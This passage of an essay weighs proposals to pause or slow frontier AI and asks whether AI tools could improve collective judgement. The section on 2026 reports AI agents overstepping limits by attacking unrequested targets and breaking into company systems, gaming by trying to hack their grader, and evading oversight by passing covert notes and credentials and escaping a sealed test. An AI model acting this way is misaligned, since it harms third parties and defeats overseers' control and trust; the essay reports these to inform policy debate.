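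Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that waiting for research alone to produce a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Institutions could then learn in months, but only while their mistakes were small enough to survive, and Tegmark doubts they will be with very capable AI.

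### The proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter in which thousands of people called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. They wanted companies to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. No major company paused. Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, an investment newsletter, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, declined to sign.

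By September 2026, Amodei had come to favour slowing down, though he still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of studying them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

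His argument about 2023 applies better to technical research than to institutions. Companies and governments didn't need a deceptive model to study before they could draft audit rules, train inspectors or work out which agency should be in charge. If they had used those six months to start on these tasks, they might have been further along when the dangerous models arrived.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a delay of any particular length. One signatory added that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse.

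Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on advanced AI with no end date. Bostrom notes that it would also cover the computing infrastructure for such systems and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to create genetically engineered geniuses in the meantime would take decades, since a child conceived in 2030 would not turn 30 until about 2060. The ban would therefore have to last for more than a generation. If the plan involved editing embryos, governments would also have to allow a practice that 75 countries now prohibit.

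Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, takes a middle position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

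President Trump, by contrast, vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into his tax bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Chinese critics have called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

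Some people in the industry distrust both the regulators and the companies asking for regulation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that Amodei explains at length how to keep AI trustworthy but says nothing about how to keep officials trustworthy once they have the power to switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors.

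### How much time a pause buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but set out several steps to slow it. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art, the company would not use that model to make future models more capable, though it could use it for safety research. Amodei wanted Congress to require every leading company to observe a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

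These waiting periods target recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Lifland used a computer model to estimate how much each measure would slow AI progress. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that companies comply throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

| Measure | Nominal length | Estimated delay |
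|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed training | At least six weeks, once | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Anthropic's waiting period, if companies keep it up | 14 days after each leading model | 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| Proposed legal waiting period | 60–90 days after each leading model | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for office work |

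The six-week pause amounts to a delay of a few days, mainly because the company's other research continues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this but thought the smaller projects would make up for only part of the lost time. Lifland also suspects his figure is slightly too low.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead over its rivals and still give society almost no extra time.

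Olle Häggström is much harsher than Lifland about the 14 days. In an earlier post, he compared Amodei to a motorist who drives through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and says the driver needs to stop. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, Anthropic's models will reach the level he fears in six more generations. Even if each 14-day wait held up the whole process, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

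### Ways a delay could backfire

Bostrom argues for a brief, late pause, but he also lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many of them would damage the institutions that the delay was supposed to improve. How likely they are depends partly on who imposes the pause.

A leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions. This delay would require no new authority and would end automatically when a rival caught up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. A strictly enforced international ban would be the most effective delay, because development could not continue anywhere, but it would also be the hardest to end.

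If only some countries or companies paused, others might carry on in secret or in places with weaker rules. For China, the best reply to this worry is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Losing computing power also sets a leader back less than one might expect. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its chips falls behind by less than a third of a step.

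That reply supports a moderate slowdown better than a complete stop. If American companies stopped for ten years, Chinese companies could overtake them even without new American work to copy. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a determined government can hide banned work for many years, although a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory.

A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from companies into the military. Bostrom expects this would lead to more destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. He accepts that an international ban on every new leading system, without exemptions, might avoid the problem if countries could verify it, but governments rarely accept such limits on themselves. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes, and the organisers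 at Asilomar kept military uses of recombinant DNA off their agenda.

Enforcing a pause could also concentrate power, since the authority that stops everyone else from building AI might become oppressive. But for now, that authority would need to watch only a handful of companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. They would exempt almost every business and university, covering only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

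Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power in future, so this threshold would have to change. An authority that started by inspecting a few data centres might have to monitor thousands of smaller ones after a decade. The danger of oppression therefore grows with the length of the delay. But developing AI without a delay could also concentrate power, if one company's AI became able to build its own successors much faster than anyone else's.

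A delay can also end in a huge leap if companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods. If the computing power available for training grew fourfold each year, the first model after a two-year halt could use 16 times as much as the last one before it, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from models of intermediate size. A pause agreement could prevent this by letting companies increase the size of their models only gradually once training resumed. It could also limit chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, or the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland prefers. Better algorithms are harder to control because researchers can devise them without a data centre.

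People who warn early can lose credibility. If a pause comes too soon, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. If nobody heeds a warning and nothing terrible happens, people may ignore the next one. Nobody paused after the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, yet in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A serious incident had revived the idea. But governments cannot count on getting a warning that is both survivable and frightening enough to persuade people.

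A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer another decade's delay, even if the old and sick would rather take the risk. To prevent this, the pause could expire unless governments vote to renew it. Judging by the history of arms control, a strict agreement between great powers is more likely to collapse than to last forever. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases and worries mainly about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion.

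An automatic end date does not satisfy people who think a launch would kill everyone, because they would rather never resume than resume on schedule without a solution. They can reasonably reply that a government could later lift a mistaken ban, but nobody could undo extinction. That is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want to resume, if background risk stays low during the wait.

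### What companies and governments learned in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. Amodei says the agents in the test attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved similarly could take over computers across the whole internet.

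*Import AI 468*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an early warning at OpenAI. An agent found it could save files in a shared store and left a note there for another. Soon the agents were exchanging so many messages that the store broke down. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the compromised credentials and fixed the software flaw. The agents later attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, using messages to share credentials and techniques.

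Clark reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz believes OpenAI kept training the same model after this. Clark says he has no inside knowledge and urges OpenAI to explain what it did. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI repaired the damage but continued to develop a model that had learned to cause it.

Other companies had similar incidents. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic's model Claude escaped from a supposedly sealed test and reached systems belonging to three real companies.

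Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed down somewhat. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began moving over 100 employees from improving models to protecting them. Directed preparation of this sort can make a short delay useful.

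But the companies' promises have been a poor guide to what they do. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily postponed its next model, though no pledge or incident had forced it to.

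Competition still limits what each company will do alone. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing leading models after September. Anthropic released two in November, the same month it went public. It then paused further general releases until it could better detect misuse. Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

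The response lags for lead and asbestos ended with a binding decision. OpenAI's September pause came much faster, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI can end it whenever it likes. The United States had still made no equivalent binding decision on AI in December 2026, more than three and a half years after the 2023 letter, if that letter counts as the first credible warning.

The US government has mostly relied on cooperation. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan in August to vet leading models before general release, but noted that companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may spread good practice, but it is voluntary,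 so a company could ignore it if a rival was about to overtake.

European regulators have stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are much less useful against a dangerous model that an American company keeps for its own research. They are also too new for anyone to know whether the Commission would use them against a popular product.

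The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House has encouraged further cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The United States and China acted after an incident that injured nobody, which is an improvement. But a hotline helps governments manage accidents without limiting what either builds.

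### When a delay could end

A delay until institutions are "better" has no clear end point. To be workable, it would need conditions that outsiders can check and a rough estimate of how long each would take to meet.

Independent evaluation is probably the quickest institution to set up. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and had begun working with some by the end of November. Under the rules it proposed in June, every large developer would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have only partly kept their promises of access because they have valuable secrets to protect. He also doubts tests and audits will have much effect unless companies face consequences for failing them.

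It would be a good sign if an evaluator published findings that embarrassed a company and still kept its access afterwards. Willing companies could reach that point within a year, but a reluctant one would probably need a legal order.

Evaluators also need to agree on what standards a model must meet. OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. For the first, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its model was doing. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would give companies a common measure, but two models that predict text equally well could behave very differently as agents.

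The power to stop a model requires a law and an agency that can enforce it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants that power to cover training and use inside companies as well as public releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its present enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later.

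Governments can move faster after a disaster. Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created in August 1958, just over two years after two airliners collided above the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. But its founders could draw on an existing aviation agency and decades of experience with aircraft. An AI agency would also have to recruit staff who could earn far more at the companies they inspected. The best evidence of real authority would be a case where the agency blocked a valuable model and the company complied.

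Verification between rival states is likely to take longest. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. A complete stop would be harder to negotiate than a slowdown but much easier to verify, because inspectors wouldn't have to find out what each computer was working on. This is a point in favour of Lifland's and Häggström's proposals. Even so, American and Soviet inspectors began checking each other's missile sites only in 1988, more than 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis.

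Better monitoring would not necessarily persuade rivals to stop. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and Columbia, in which two firms develop a technology that could destroy them both. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. If they have little trust in each other, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. In that case, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop less dangerous. Stopping together becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A slow inspection system might therefore do little good, or even do harm, until it became faster.

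People who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone will also want proof that someone knows how to make it safe. Lifland would wait until researchers knew this with high confidence, and does not think they are only a year or two from that point. Nobody has yet described a test that would settle the question. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out.

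Amodei's extra year or two might be long enough to establish independent evaluation and, at the pace of American aviation reform, an agency with the power to stop a model. It would probably be too short for full verification between the United States and China. But work on all three could begin before any delay, as the employees who signed the July letter requested. If creating the agency took two years, a government that wanted it in place by the start of 2029 would have to begin in January 2027, when a new Congress takes office and Anthropic plans to resume training.

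## Whether AI could itself improve collective judgement

Agencies and treaties take years to set up, partly because people need time to foresee what might go wrong, settle their differences and check what others tell them. AI could do some of this work much faster. The main alternative to waiting is therefore to use AI of limited power to make better decisions before building more dangerous systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends building such tools now so that they are already in wide use when AI begins to transform research.

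AI tools could forecast events, help people who disagree find common ground, check claims, or monitor agreements between states. A system might do one of these well and be useless for the others. Most of the evidence so far concerns forecasting.

### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly tests AI bots against its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026. Luck alone could easily produce a gap that small. The four best individual forecasters were still human. Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together trailed by 12 points. In September an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best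 human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result in July 2026 on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes it in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also notes that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. But the superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either.

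Copying a market doesn't help a government whose question has no market. Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if they paused AI development for two years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay based partly on conversations with the institute's staff, says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The essay also explains why even a good conditional forecast can mislead. A government might pause AI because a serious accident has just happened, so catastrophe could be more likely in scenarios with a pause even if pausing makes people safer.

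The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can replay the game from the same point with one thing changed, which they can't do with history. It is also impractical to wait fifty years to score a fifty-year forecast. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is what anyone planning a delay most needs to predict.

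Governments have begun to buy AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government. This is not evidence that officials made better decisions as a result.

### Finding agreement

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote their opinion on a political question. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted which drafts the members would endorse. The members criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it.

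*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This lead is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), groups were less divided after the process. The AI at first weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it tended to give them too much weight.

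Critics object to the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández, who points out that designers make moral choices when they decide what the system should optimise. The experiments also measured whether people liked a statement, and a group can like a statement that is false. If thousands of groups used the same mediator, its errors would affect all of them, just as the newspaper's errors affected all thirty voters who copied it in the earlier example.

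Human attention also limits what a mediator can do. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people would lose the chance to change their own minds by arguing.

In early 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents how the area should develop over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast about a million votes on one another's ideas, and AI tools from Google helped sort and summarise the ideas. Officials heard from far more people than could fit in a town hall, though only from those who chose to take part. It is unclear whether the county will make better decisions as a result.

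### Checking claims and winning arguments

An AI that can quickly find the evidence for or against a claim could help voters and ministers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

But an AI that can talk people out of false beliefs can also talk them into new ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared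 for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

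The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

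The same skill can be used to inform or manipulate. People who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up, and they felt they had learned just as much. Since people can't tell from the conversation whether they are being informed, accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the AI. Users' satisfaction is little evidence of accuracy, so outsiders would need to test a fact-checking system and publish its error rates.

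Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change a society's values, but a campaign could hold many, and a vote taken the day after a conversation might be hard to reverse.

### Reliance on AI

Accurate AI could still make people worse at judging for themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some volunteers access to GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints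 or explanations solved 76%.

People chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so the second comparison may partly reflect how motivated they were. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants had less reason to think than a cabinet minister deciding on a war, since nobody earned more for getting a problem right.

Other experiments, however, support the same conclusion. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later skill at logic puzzles depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect persists even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate. Grossmann's definition of wise reasoning included recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Officials might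 protect their judgement by writing down an estimate before they see the AI's.

### Monitoring agreements

AI could make treaties easier to enforce by searching satellite images, shipping records or computer logs for signs of cheating. Faster detection would reduce what states could gain by cheating. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine surveillance that protects secrets and "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement automatically. These are proposals rather than test results.

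False alarms would be a serious problem. Imagine a system that checks 10,000 sites a year, of which ten are cheating. If it catches 90% of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it will raise about 109 alarms, only nine of them correct. Human inspectors could follow up all 109, but automatic retaliation would be disastrous. Each country would also have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the software.

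### Why some problems cannot wait for superintelligence

Some people hope to avoid most of this work by leaving the remaining problems to superintelligence, if it turns out to be safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for tasks such as searching for new drugs, where future AI would soon far exceed anything people do now. But they expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human decisions speed up much less. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

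Help from superintelligence could come too late. A small group might first use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and that group would control any superintelligence that followed. Treaties take years to negotiate. Leaders who took office before superintelligence existed might distrust it or listen only to the advice they like.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner will have no selfish reason to offer the loser anything. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will leave the other with 20% of the resulting power and resources. If quadrupling a country's wealth only doubles its value to that country, a guaranteed 20% is worth 45% as much to it as the whole, while a 20% chance of getting everything is worth only 20% as much.

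That also makes the bargain hard to enforce. A country that had lost the race might be unable to retaliate if the winner broke its promise. Forethought concedes that making such commitments credible is very difficult. The argument also depends on the transition being fast. If it took fifty years, there would be time to try AI advice on small problems, replace bad leaders and negotiate with better information.

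### The long reflection

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could agree to send no probes beyond the solar system for now, to give people time to decide how to share out the stars. Ord had proposed a much broader version of this idea in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe. It would then spend as long as it needed on a "long reflection" about what kind of future is best, before doing anything it could not undo. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested that such a reflection could be worth spending many centuries on. He doubted that it would happen but thought people should try to come close.

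The case for a long period of reflection is that mistakes about values could be permanent once people can spread them across the galaxy or build them into machines. If humanity really were safe, thinking for another thousand years would do little harm by comparison. People could also use the time to work out fair compromises, so they would not all have to reach the same moral views.

But somebody would have to stop anyone who wanted to act early. Hanson objected in 2021 that this would take something close to a world government. Choosing a wise council would itself take wisdom, and a council chosen by today's great powers would protect their interests. If AI advisers led the discussion, the companies that trained them could steer it without anyone noticing, because Hackenburg's participants were so bad at judging accuracy. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, Mowshowitz observes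 that many people now reject handing the future over to AI, but that the known alternatives all look worse once superintelligence exists.

People need much less wisdom to postpone an irreversible choice than to make it well, so the plan is not completely circular. They would still have to keep the peace, let critics speak and be able to remove whoever was in charge. Those conditions are demanding, and they might have to hold for centuries. The treaties that directly limited the American and Soviet arsenals lasted decades at most.

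### What would have to arrive first

Decisions would have to improve before dangerous AI arrives. Forecasting systems would need a published record on conditional questions, fact-checkers would need independent audits, and governments would need several systems that do not share the same errors. Officials would also need to be able to use these systems. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models. American intelligence agencies took decades to adopt even Kent's much simpler proposal.

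How much AI tools must reduce risk to match the benefit of a delay depends on what people would do with the delay. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 2% of its value each year as society improves, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting five years raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81.5%. AI tools would match this if they cut the transition risk to 18.5% before an immediate launch. But if a two-year safety project could halve the transition risk, the tools would have to cut it to about 10%.

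Much of the useful AI already exists. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, so good forecasts don't require far more powerful models. A pause on stronger systems would leave these tools available and give people time to test and adopt them. People would lose more from a pause if the help they still lacked, such as a reliable way to verify a treaty, required AI that was itself too dangerous to build.

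The tools could also make a delay more useful. If they increased the yearly fall in transition risk from 2% to 10%, a five-year wait would reduce a 20% risk to about 12%, instead of 18%. But the persuasive systems would also be available during those five years, and campaigns and companies may adopt them faster than governments adopt the forecasting tools.
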